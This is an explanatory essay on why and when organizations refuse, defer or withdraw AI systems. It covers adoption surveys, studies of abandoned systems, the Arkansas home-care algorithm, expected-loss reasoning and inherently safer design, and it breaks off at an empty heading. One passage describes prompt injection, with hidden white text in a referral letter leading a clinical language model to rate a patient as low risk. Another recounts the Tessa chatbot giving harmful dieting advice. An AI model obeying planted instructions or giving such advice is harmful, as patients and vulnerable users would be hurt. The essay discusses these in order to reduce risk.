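# When refusing or withdrawing AI is the safer choice for an organization

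## What does it mean for an organization to refuse or withdraw AI?

An organization refuses AI when it decides not to build, buy or use a particular AI system, or not to use AI for a particular task. It withdraws AI when it stops using a system it already runs. Companies, hospitals and public agencies do both, sometimes because of cost and sometimes because a court or public outcry leaves them little choice. Some do so because they judge that the system could injure people or give an attacker a way in, and that staff with paper charts or older machinery would do the work more safely.

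Arkansas made a well-documented withdrawal. The state had begun to use an algorithm called RUGS to set how many hours of in-home care each person on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, would receive. Many people with chronic disabilities lost hours, and when one of them wrote in, nobody in the state could explain the cut. The letter asked officials to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by people. Officials resisted, as Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues recount in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), and the state dropped RUGS three years later, after a state court had invalidated it. (Their cases include systems of hand-written rules as well as machine learning. The choice facing the organization is much the same with either.)

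An organization that doesn't use AI has not necessarily refused it. Interviewers for DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, spoke in spring 2025 to a British firm that had never had an AI system and had no plan to get one. The interviewee, who logged the firm's epidemiological and statistical data, could picture AI doing that job, "but it's figuring out how it's done." On that account, nobody at the firm had considered a particular system and turned it down.

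### One hospital tool, several decisions

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital an alert tool that reads each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results and warns the nurses when someone seems likely to develop sepsis, an out-of-control reaction to infection that can kill. If the managers examine the tool and decide not to use it, that is *refusal*. A refusal can cover a single use of AI, so the same hospital might still use AI to schedule its operating rooms.

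The managers might instead postpone the decision until a neighboring hospital has a year of results. This is *deferral*, and it gives the hospital *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Some of the firms in DSIT's interviews were deferring in this sense, since they wanted AI to become more established before they adopted it. Managers can easily fail to revisit the decision, though. If they never set a date to do so, the hospital has in effect refused AI without anyone having to argue for refusing it.

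Suppose the hospital buys the tool and finds after some months that it works badly for patients on dialysis, whose blood results look abnormal anyway. The hospital can switch the alerts off for those patients and keep them for everyone else. This is *selective disengagement*, in which the organization keeps the system but turns it off for defined cases, users or conditions. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) calls this "algorithmic resignation."

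If the hospital turns the tool off on every ward, that is *withdrawal*, and the nurses need another way to spot sepsis. They might score each patient's vital signs on a paper chart every four hours and call a doctor when the score passes a set threshold. The chart is an *analog fallback*, a manual, paper or mechanical way of doing the work without the digital system. Even a hospital that never withdraws a tool has reason to keep a fallback, because the tool also stops working when the network goes down.

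Researchers mostly write about *abandonment*, and they define it differently. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) defines it as an organization's decision to stop building or using an AI system, at any stage and for any reason, and uses a separate term, non-development, for the decision not to build a proposed system at all. Johnson and colleagues include the decision not to build, but count only decisions that an organization makes because of harm the system does or might do. So a hospital that stops building an alert tool because the budget runs out has abandoned it by the first definition but not by the second. It has not withdrawn the tool under either, since the tool was never in use. The difference matters when comparing counts of abandoned systems. Chappidi and Singh do not treat abandonment as good or bad in itself, since it can stop a tool that does not work or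 one that would have helped.

### Who says no

Scholarship on technology often uses "refusal" to describe resistance by the people a technology is used on. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Amazon delivery drivers who put stickers over the AI cameras that the company had installed to watch them. They call this action "from below" and distinguish it from the decisions that owners, purchasers and governing bodies make "from above." Refusal by an organization is a decision from above, made by people who can bind everyone else.

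An organization's decision about AI can easily differ from what its staff do. A nurse who silences every alarm from an AI alert tool has not withdrawn it. The hospital still pays for the tool and is responsible for it, and its managers may still believe that it protects patients. A hospital can also refuse an AI note-taking system while its doctors paste patient notes into a chatbot on their own phones.

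It is hard to say how often this happens on hospital wards, but statistics for business as a whole show a gap between firms' use of AI and their workers' use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, while workers used it in 23% of firms. Either kind of use can occur without the other, according to the paper. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics puts AI use at 55% of employees and 35% of businesses with ten or more staff. Part of that gap arises because the figure for individuals covers education as well as work and includes the self-employed.

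Individuals can have serious reasons for not using AI. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren't using AI*, reports Gallup data in which nearly half of the workers who did not use it had ethical objections or worried about privacy and security. Their abstention changes their own work, but the system keeps running for their colleagues, with the same access to data.

A failed project differs from either kind of refusal. The hospital might have been unable to collect enough patient records to train its alert tool, or the nurses in the pilot might hardly have used it. Chappidi and Singh list both problems among the reasons AI projects end. The ward has no tool, just as it would after a refusal, but nobody has concluded that the ward is safer without one. A fair test is whether the managers would have gone ahead without the obstacle. If so, the project failed; if they would still have said no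 because they thought the danger too great, they refused. Real cases can be less clear, as when a pilot's poor results make managers lose interest in the whole idea. Arkansas is hard to classify for a different reason, because officials there defended the algorithm until a court struck it down. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the state had weighed the risks well.

### How many organizations use AI

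Official counts still find that most organizations do not use AI, though the share that do is rising fast. In the United States, 25.0% of business establishments were using it and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to Census Bureau figures that Goldman Sachs published at the start of December 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Seven months earlier the share was 19.8%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the Bureau then asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services," and it now asks about use in any business function.

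European statistics offices usually leave out firms with fewer than ten staff, which raises their figures for AI use. Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* puts the share of German firms using AI in 2026 at 37%, and at 73% among firms with 250 or more staff. Statistik Austria (2026), the Austrian statistics office, gives 20% for the European Union in 2025, with Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5%.

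Estimates of AI adoption depend on who is surveyed and what they are asked. Bonney and colleagues find that 18% of American firms use AI, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees, because large firms adopt more than small ones. Surveys of senior executives produce much higher figures, which the ONS puts at around 78% of firms in the United States and 71% in Britain, because an executive can say yes if any part of the company uses any AI technology. Only 10% of the British businesses that had adopted AI told the ONS that they used it extensively.

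Most firms that don't use AI have not refused it. According to Statistik Austria, 86% of the EU firms that did not use AI in 2025 had never considered it, and 14% had considered it but gone no further. Since non-users made up 80% of all firms, only about one firm in nine had considered AI and stopped there. Even that figure overstates refusal, because the reason these firms gave most often was a lack of in-house expertise (10% of all non-users). Legal uncertainty came next at 8% and data protection at 7%, while 3% cited ethical concerns. A firm without expertise may have sensibly judged that it could not check the system's output, or it may just have had nobody to set the system up.

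American firms give similar answers. Nationally, 56.2% did not plan to use AI in the next six months and another 22.2% were unsure, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. North Carolina's firms answer much like the country's. Among those with no plans to use AI, about 63% said that it did not apply to their business, as Smith notes in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. About 22% named privacy or security concerns, which is roughly one in eight of all the state's firms. The share that had turned AI down over security is probably smaller. One in ten firms in the state did not know whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks, so they had neither adopted it on purpose nor refused it.

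### Where a failure does serious harm

For most of these firms, the stakes are low. If an AI system drafts a poor advertisement, someone rewrites it. In a *safety-critical* setting, such as an intensive care unit or a railway signal box, a malfunction can kill or seriously injure people. In a *security-sensitive* setting, such as a bank's payment system, someone has a motive to attack and could steal or damage a great deal. The two settings call for different kinds of evidence. A trial can estimate the rate of ordinary errors, but an attacker looks for the one input that makes the system fail, so a good record in normal use gives little reassurance against attack.

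Many places are both, especially those that rely on *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as the pumps in a water works or the breakers on a power grid. Hospitals also use it for ventilation and oxygen supply. An office can often restore a corrupted file from a backup, but a water works can't recover the water released by a wrongly opened valve.

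How much harm a system can do also depends on its *authority exposure*, meaning the data, connected systems and powers to act that an organization gives it. Suppose one version of the alert tool reads vital signs and lights a lamp at the nurses' station, while another uses a language model that reads the whole patient file, including letters, and can order tests and change drug doses. The second could do far more damage, even if both spot sepsis equally well. It is also open to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a language model reads so that the model acts on them. For example, a line of white text in a referral letter could make the model rate the patient as low risk.

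The hospital can reduce the risk by testing the tool on its own patients, cutting off access that the tool does not need, and requiring a pharmacist to confirm each change of dose. The risk to weigh in the decision is the *residual risk*, which remains after all practical safeguards are in place. If an inexpensive safeguard would remove a danger, that danger is a reason to install the safeguard rather than to refuse the tool. A fix that the vendor promises for next year does not reduce the current risk.

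### Compared with what?

Residual risk alone doesn't determine whether the hospital should refuse or withdraw the tool, because its patients are also at risk without it. The usual rule is to compare a safety measure with the *replaced process*, the way people do the work now or would do it without the AI system, and people make errors in that process too.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose 50 patients a year develop sepsis on the wards in question. Nurses with paper charts catch 35 of them in time, and nurses with the alert tool catch 42. With the tool, eight patients are still diagnosed late, but that is seven fewer than with the charts. If the hospital refused the tool because of those eight, 15 patients a year would be diagnosed late.

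The comparison can also favor working without the tool. Its false alarms may pull nurses away from other patients, and the sepsis figures don't include the resulting harm. Nurses' mistakes tend to happen one at a time, on different wards and nights, whereas a faulty update or an attack could stop the tool's alerts on every ward at once. A fair comparison therefore covers the whole job, as staff do it with and without the tool, and counts rare disasters as well as everyday mistakes.

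The AI should also be compared with the process it would actually replace, with the staff the hospital has at three in the morning. That process may be existing software rather than work done by a person. Among American firms that use AI, 16.1% told the Census Bureau that it had replaced existing software or equipment, and 10.1% that it had replaced a task done by an employee, according to the NC Department of Commerce. The alert tool may be replacing an older alarm program that the nurses have learned to ignore.

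Declining an AI system is a reasoned judgement about risk only if someone with the power to decide has compared the residual risk of that system, with the authority it would hold, against the risk of the work as people now do it. Firms that never considered AI have not made this comparison, and neither have many that adopted it. When DSIT's interviewers asked one small British transport business why it had taken up AI, it answered that "everyone seems to be using it and everyone is talking about it."

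## Why do organizations stop using AI systems?

The reasons given for dropping an AI system depend a good deal on who reports them. Journalists and campaigners mostly write about discrimination, loss of privacy and lawsuits. The people who build AI systems talk more about missing data, poor results and a lack of money or time. This is probably largely because the two groups see different systems, since a project abandoned during testing rarely makes the news.

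### Public cases and private ones

Chappidi and Singh collected cases of both kinds. They needed a list of reasons to look for, so they began by reviewing about 160 academic papers, industry reports and pieces of journalism on what can stop an AI project. They sorted the reasons into six categories:

- ethical concerns, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, misuse, or people relying on the system too much
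- stakeholder feedback, meaning advice or protest from employees, users, campaigners or the people whose data the system uses
- development problems, such as poor results in testing or having no reliable way to check the system's answers
- organizational dynamics, such as a change of priorities or weak support from senior managers
- resource constraints, which include money, computing power, skilled staff and time
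- legal and regulatory concerns, including data protection law and liability

A complaint can fall into more than one category. For example, a union's objection that a hiring tool discriminates is both an ethical concern and stakeholder feedback. Chappidi and Singh treat feedback as a separate category because organizations sometimes take a problem seriously only once somebody outside the project raises it.

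The researchers took their public cases from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of AI and algorithm incidents and controversies, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched its notes on how each organization had responded for words such as "suspension," "withdrawal" and "scrapped," and found 143 entries. They removed 52 that did not involve AI, or in which the organization had only modified the system or had later brought it back. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases (85%), the system was already in use when the organization abandoned it. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases. Bias came up in 41 of those, and privacy or security also came up in 41. A lack of resources played a part in only four cases.

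The figure of 81 is weaker evidence than it looks because the repository exists to record harm and controversy, so most of its entries presumably raise ethical concerns, whether or not the organization gave up the system. The 91 cases make up less than 5% of the entries, so organizations usually kept their systems, as far as the volunteers who maintain the database know. An ethical complaint alone therefore can't explain why these organizations stopped.

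Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners to reach systems that never make the news, recruiting through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. The 28 people who qualified described 12 systems that their organizations had abandoned, five that they thought should have been abandoned, and 23 that they considered justified. One team gave up on software for spotting fraudulent cryptocurrency users because it could not reliably label which users were frauds. Another stopped building its own language model, partly because buying one was easier.

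This table compares the public cases with the practitioners' cases. The paper's text and its own table give different counts for four categories in the public cases, so this table includes both. A case can have several reasons.

| Reason | Public cases (91) | Practitioners' cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
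| Development problems | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organizational dynamics | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 |

The contrast is large enough that it holds despite the disagreement over counts, but 17 cases from volunteers can't establish how common each reason is. The 17 also include the five systems that the organizations kept developing, so managers heard some of these reasons and did not act on them. One respondent had warned a client that a language model for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first." Most respondents knew of no formal procedure for deciding whether to stop.

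Even when an organization withdraws an AI system publicly, the reason it gives may not be the main one. Critics had complained that Stanford's language model Alpaca spread misinformation, but when the university took it offline, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. A researcher who relied on that statement would record resource constraints as the reason.

### How many projects fail before use

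*Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports a far larger survey by S&P Global, which sells market research on technology. The company questioned 1,006 people online in October and November 2024. It found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production had risen from 17% to 42% in a year. The average organization scrapped 46% of its *proofs of concept*, the small trial versions built before a full system.

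The jump from 17% to 42% probably exaggerates the change. A company counts only if it drops most of its projects, so a modest rise in failures can push many companies past that threshold at once. Failure was also common before generative AI. In a 2021 survey, companies abandoned 39% of machine-learning projects at the proof-of-concept stage (S&P Global, 2022). Respondents were also asked to estimate the percentage for their whole organization "to the best of your knowledge."

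The survey gives little evidence of why organizations stop using AI systems. Asked about the challenges they faced with AI, 29% of respondents named confidence in its accuracy, 29% budgets, 28% resistance from staff, 27% resistance from customers and 27% a shortage of skills. These figures are too close to identify a main cause, and they cover difficulties in general, not the reasons particular projects ended. A fifth of respondents said that a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or led their organization to cancel it, but it is not clear how many of these organizations judged the project too dangerous to run without those skills.

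The 2024 figures are two years old, and later surveys more often describe projects that stall than projects that end. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) discusses S&P Global's next survey, in which many initiatives remained in limited deployment although respondents thought most projects delivered value. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only 25% of respondents had moved 40% or more of their AI pilots into production. Both firms sell advice or research to companies adopting technology, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

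Scrapping a proof of concept is rarely a withdrawal, because people are still doing the work the old way and the system has usually had no chance to hurt anyone. Trials are meant to show which projects to drop, so a company that never dropped a proof of concept would either be choosing its projects extremely well or ignoring the results.

### How outside pressure ends a system

Withdrawals of systems already in use are better documented, mostly because people campaigned for them. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, 16 of them outside the United States. In 24 of the campaigns, the organization had abandoned the system in at least one place by the time of writing. The researchers used news reports, court documents and social media posts to build a timeline for each case, and found that events fell into six phases: discovery, diagnosis,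 dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

Pittsburgh's use of predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime is likely, went through most of these stages. The city began a pilot in February 2017 without telling the public, so residents could *discover* it only in October 2018, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an evaluation. Students there began a *diagnosis* by filing records requests, which revealed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighborhoods concerned. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, they *disseminated* their criticism through online teach-ins and a petition that drew 3,600 signatures. The city replied that the pilot had ended, and there was little other *dialogue*. In September the city council made its *decision* and banned predictive policing permanently. The stage after that is *death*, when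 an organization moves away from the system and the people it harmed may seek redress.

Other campaigns skip or repeat phases, and some take much longer than others. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, gave the kind of dieting advice that can trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused her of lying. Two days later the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. In Jordan, by contrast, an algorithm that decides which poor families receive cash was still in use after Human Rights Watch published a critical investigation of it.

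Johnson and colleagues compared the quick cases with the slow and unsuccessful ones to find out why they differed. Anyone could talk to the chatbot Tessa and post the result, whereas families scored by a benefits agency may not know that an algorithm exists. An organization can also switch off a chatbot without rebuilding anything else, but when other procedures depend on an algorithm, officials must first find another way to do the work. A public agency can shorten the process by announcing its plans in advance. Missouri released its proposed home-care algorithm for comment before using it, and legal aid groups worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients.

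Press coverage can also speed up a decision to stop. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment, and it decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it. Lawsuits took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid recipients worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement. Passing a new law to ban a type of system, as several cities did with facial recognition, was much faster than challenging it in court under existing law.

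The researchers chose these 40 cases partly for the amount of public documentation, so the comparison is suggestive and can't be used to estimate the odds of success. Nearly all the factors they identify concern who can see the system and who can put pressure on its owner, and severity of harm is not among them. An organization might therefore withdraw an embarrassing chatbot within days but leave a more dangerous system running for years because the people it harms don't know it exists or have nobody to speak for them.

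For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) asked experts and searched the web for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, including 32 in policing and justice and 12 in welfare. Officials' or politicians' own doubts about whether the system worked contributed to the decision in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical journalism in 24 and legal action in 19.

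Effectiveness comes first here, while ethical concerns dominate the AIAAIC cases. This difference must come partly from how the researchers classified cases, because a system that makes mistakes about people is often both ineffective and unjust. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud. It wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their homes. Someone classifying the case could fairly list poor performance, unfairness, public protest or the law as the reason the state stopped using it. After federal pressure and a lawsuit, the state stopped using the software for fraud assessments, and in 2017 its legislature required staff to make them manually.

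Of the 61 cases Redden and colleagues studied, 31 ended after the system had gone into full use. Government reviews or legal challenges led to 18 of these cancellations, and 17 involved critical press coverage. The other 30 systems never reached full use, which Redden and colleagues see as the public sector taking care before it acts. Some cases fit that description. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried out the predictive policing program PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided not to continue. A child welfare agency in Los Angeles County dropped a risk-scoring tool after a pilot because staff could not see how it scored families. But 18 of the 30 were bans or moratoriums, many of them imposed on facial recognition by city councils after years of campaigning, and some of the police forces concerned may already have been using the technology.

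### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Before Arkansas adopted an algorithm for its home-care program, the state had relied for decades on nurses to judge how much help each disabled or elderly person needed. One recipient, Bradley Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and change position. Based on a nurse's assessment, the state had paid for 56 hours of care a week, which his parents provided, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020).

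In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm called RUGs ("resource utilization groups"), which placed each person in a group based on medical diagnoses and answers to questions about their needs. The state then allotted hours of care by group. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, describes the effect on people with quadriplegia, cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis as devastating. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*, Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, said that most recipients went from about eight hours of care a day to about five.

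Legal Aid sued, and on May 14, 2018 a county judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The judge found that the state had not given adequate public notice before it was used for about 8,000 people. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the order barred the method only until the department had properly adopted it as a rule. So the state didn't need to show that RUGs measured people's needs well, let alone better than nurses did.

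The department appealed and reissued the rule. In September 2018 a legislative panel let the new version go forward, although a member assured protesters that RUGs "is not the system we want." By December the state was proposing to scrap the algorithm, which was then in use, and to calculate hours from the minutes of help a person needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals*. It took three years to end RUGs, and the court order was only one step in that process.

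The replacement system was simpler but still relied on algorithms, and the nurses did not get their old role back. It classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, and many lost their care before they had a chance to appeal. Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukemia, had her weekly hours cut from 33 to 24 after the new assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. She was one of three plaintiffs in a settlement announced in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023). The state paid them $460,000 and agreed to repair its appeals process, explain cuts properly and keep key statistics. Johnson and colleagues treat this payment as redress for RUGs, but the plaintiffs' side ties it to the replacement system.

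### Why stopped systems come back

Arkansas replaced one formula with another because it still wanted to set hours by formula. Other states want to do the same. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, compares the algorithms that five states use to decide who qualifies for home care under Medicaid. In May 2026, according to the National Health Law Program, legal groups sued Nebraska over a new assessment system whose algorithm, they say, cuts home care for many people. When one state withdraws a system, other states still face pressure on their budgets, and companies still sell assessment software.

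A vendor can keep selling a product after a customer drops it. The Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing program PredPol in 2020. Within a month or so the company had renamed itself Geolitica, and it still had contracts with dozens of other American cities, many of them undisclosed. In 2023 the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter bought some of Geolitica's technology. Johnson and colleagues call this "reincarnation" and point out that vendors often escape the cost of a failure. When Arkansas settled, the state paid the whole sum, even though interRAI had developed the algorithm.

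Chappidi and Singh also found other ways that AI systems stay in use or return after an organization withdraws them. Some suspensions apply in only one place, as when Uber took its self-driving cars off the road in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh. Malta halted a video surveillance program called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed the analysis of applicants' faces and kept selling the rest.

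Companies often stop AI projects for temporary reasons. Several practitioners in the survey said their organizations would probably revisit an abandoned system, one when it had "more time" and another when staff were less busy. Three reported that it was cheaper or easier to have somebody else build the tool. In those cases, the company may still use AI for the same task, but with a purchased product that it understands less well.

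An organization can sensibly return to a system it stopped using if the reason for stopping no longer applies. If HireVue's critics objected only to the facial analysis, removing it was enough. In Arkansas the law required better public notice, which the state could provide without changing anyone's hours. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organizations write down, and keep up to date, the conditions under which they would resume using an abandoned system. A hospital that withdrew a sepsis alert for missing too many cases could then ask to see the new detection rate instead of relying on the vendor's assurance that the version was new.

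Nobody has measured how often organizations bring back AI systems they have stopped using. Chappidi and Singh call reinstatement a likely outcome, but they removed reinstated systems from their sample, along with entries unrelated to AI, and don't report how many they removed for each reason. Their 91 cases are therefore systems that had apparently not returned by October 2025, and some could still return.

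### What the records leave out

Almost everything known about withdrawal comes from cases that attracted attention. Johnson and colleagues searched three incident databases, including the AIAAIC Repository, while Redden and colleagues relied mainly on experts' recollections and web searches. Some cases, including PredPol and a Dutch welfare-fraud system, appear in both collections. Adding the totals would therefore count some cases twice, and the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if each had found different cases.

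Of the 40 AI systems Johnson and colleagues studied, 24 were abandoned, but that share doesn't show how often campaigns against them succeed. The researchers stopped adding cases when they were no longer learning from new ones, which is a reasonable way to study how campaigns unfold but doesn't produce a representative sample. Campaigns that ended before a journalist noticed them are presumably missing.

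Quiet refusals are almost entirely missing from the public record. When a hospital turns down an alert tool, there is no incident to report and often no document that an outsider could find. Redden and colleagues found only three systems that governments had cancelled while still investigating or developing them. This is probably more because such cases are hard to find than because they are rare, since most governments do not publish a list of the systems they use, let alone the ones they turned down. The practitioner survey was meant to help fill this gap, but even there people were readier to describe projects that went ahead than ones that had ended.

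The missing cases matter a good deal for safety. Only one of the 61 government systems was in health, and more than half were in policing and justice. None of the 40 campaigns concerned the computers that run power grids or waterworks. If an engineer considered letting AI adjust the pumps at a treatment plant and decided against it, that may have been a very good decision, but none of these collections would include it. The published record is therefore a fairly good guide to why governments drop systems that score or watch people, but it offers little help to an operator worried about explosions or intruders.

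Most of the research also stops when the system is withdrawn, but judging whether a withdrawal was right would require following the people affected afterwards. Chappidi and Singh leave the effects of removing a system to future work. Johnson and colleagues did look at what happened afterwards, and found that most organizations did not revisit past decisions. Companies did not re-screen rejected résumés, and closed child welfare investigations stayed closed.

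There were exceptions. After protests in 2020, British exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments, and a settlement in Idaho restored people's care budgets that an algorithm had cut. These steps gave people different and very likely fairer decisions, but they do not show that the teachers' grades were more accurate.

Testing a tool before deciding whether to use it can give an agency a reason to decline it. In Britain, What Works for Children's Social Care built and tested models for predicting risk to children and found no good evidence that they worked, as Redden and colleagues report. Such results don't show how well social workers do on their own.

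Arkansas could have supported a proper comparison, because the same program used nurses' judgement, then RUGs, then a count of minutes per task. The court ordered the state to publish how many people nurses had assessed each month before 2016. A researcher could compare how many hours of care people received under each method, and how many ended up in a hospital or nursing home. The existing figures come mostly from the lawyers who sued. They suggest that people lost hours when RUGs was introduced and that many lost their care altogether after it was withdrawn. On the evidence available, withdrawing RUGs did not restore the care people had in 2015.

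## When is declining or waiting the better decision?

A hospital can't use counts of abandoned systems to decide whether to buy a sepsis alert tool, because hardly anyone followed up on what happened after those systems stopped. Its managers have to estimate the tool's possible gains and losses themselves. Most methods for doing so start from *expected loss*, which is found by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The *expected value* of a choice is its expected gain minus its expected loss.

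### A small chance of a very large loss

A hypothetical water company could save $400,000 a year in electricity by letting an AI system run its pumps. Its engineers think the system would add a 1-in-500 chance each year of a failure or break-in that contaminates the supply and costs $300 million. The expected loss is $600,000 a year, more than the saving, so the company should decline. Yet a neighboring company that adopted the same system would have a 98% chance of going ten years without such a disaster, saving $4 million and making the company that declined look timid.

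The answer depends on a probability that nobody has measured. The system would break even at 1 in 750, and people who know a technology well can disagree by far more than the gap between 1 in 500 and 1 in 750. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course handout on a book about accidents, reports that NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure on a space shuttle mission at around 1 in 100,000 or lower, while engineers and technicians closer to the equipment put it at 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. The water company's expected loss would be $3,000 a year at 1 in 100,000 and $1.5 million a year at 1 in 200.

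It takes a long record of safe operation to show that the risk is low enough. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 750, the company would need about 2,250 years of operation without one, added up across every plant that uses the system. The plants would also have to be alike for their years to be added together. When the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had its accident in 1979, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 came from reactors of that size. An AI vendor that replaces its underlying model every few months creates a similar problem, because the old version's record is only partial evidence about the new one.

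Expected loss also gives one accident that kills 100 people the same weight as 100 accidents that kill one person each. An organization can have good reason to give the single accident more weight. The organization may not survive the lawsuits, and a town of 100 that loses 50 people in a day suffers in ways that 50 scattered traffic deaths do not cause. But giving the single accident more weight can mean accepting more expected deaths. If a company turns down a system with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing 100 people, and keeps a process that kills two people every year, it accepts one more expected death a year to avoid the risk of a disaster. That may be defensible, but the people who decide should know they are making this tradeoff.

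### Removing a hazard instead of guarding it

When nobody can reliably estimate a small chance of harm, removing the hazard may be better than guarding against it. Chemical engineers took up this idea after a 1974 explosion killed 28 people at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. According to The Chemical Engineer's profile *Trevor Kletz*, the accident prompted Kletz, an industry safety adviser, to write "What you Don't Have, Can't Leak." In a 1977 lecture, he had suggested that companies eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012).

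Engineers call this *inherently safer design*, and AIChE lists four ways to achieve it: substitution, simplification, moderation and minimization. For example, a village built on high ground does not need dikes. Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it in an inert material, creating dynamite.

The same methods can reduce an AI system's authority exposure. The hospital could minimize the alert tool's inputs by supplying pulse, temperature and blood results but not the patient's letters, so that nobody could hide instructions for the tool in a letter. It could moderate the tool by letting it recommend a test but not order one. It could also substitute a fixed scoring formula for a language model, or leave out connections to other hospital software that the tool doesn't need. These steps limit the damage even from new attacks, which a filter that recognizes known attacks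 may miss.

Kletz's qualification, "where feasible," matters. A tool that never sees the letters will miss a recent operation mentioned only in a letter. A system that adjusts drug doses automatically needs the power to change them, so the hospital can't remove that hazard and keep the system. It must either guard against the hazard or refuse the system.

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a test for such choices in *Normal Accidents* (1984), the book that the Ohio University handout reviews. His argument starts with the accident at Three Mile Island, where four things went wrong within thirteen seconds. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, operators could easily have dealt with any one of them, but the four together misled them, and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow blames two features of the plant. It had *interactive complexity*, meaning that its parts could affect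 each other in unplanned ways, and *tight coupling*, meaning that a failure spread before people could work out what was happening. In a system with both, some accident will eventually get past the safeguards, however careful the staff are. Adding safeguards may not prevent this, because safeguards can fail too, and one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device.

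Perrow charted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of the alternatives. Perrow would abandon those with high potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Technologies that are somewhat less dangerous or have more expensive alternatives, such as some marine transport and DNA research, should be restricted in Perrow's view. Society should tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

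Few AI systems could cause a catastrophe in Perrow's sense, which means killing hundreds of people at once or contaminating large areas. The sepsis tool might harm patients one at a time, and if paper charts miss more cases, using them instead would leave more sepsis undetected. The tool belongs in the group to tolerate and improve. An AI system that controls the valves of a chemical plant is different because its failure could cause a catastrophe. If the existing controller does nearly as well, the company gives up little by keeping it, so Perrow's test favors refusing the AI system.

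The test has two weaknesses. First, the horizontal axis of the chart measures how bad an accident could be, not how likely it is. Perrow acknowledges that hundreds of chemical plants had for decades been capable of a disaster like the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, but that only one such disaster had happened. A leak becomes a catastrophe only if the wind carries the gas toward people living nearby and they have no warning. Second, other scholars argue that training and a commitment to safety at every level can keep dangerous systems reliable. Perrow replies that the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of accidents and near misses in America's nuclear defenses, and found the more optimistic theory inadequate.

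The more serious weakness of *Normal Accidents* is that it leaves out most of the harm from burning fossil fuels, because that harm is diffuse and happens by design rather than by accident. But a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and the resulting deaths should count as harm from that choice. So should the everyday errors of the process a hospital uses when it declines or withdraws AI.

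### What waiting is worth

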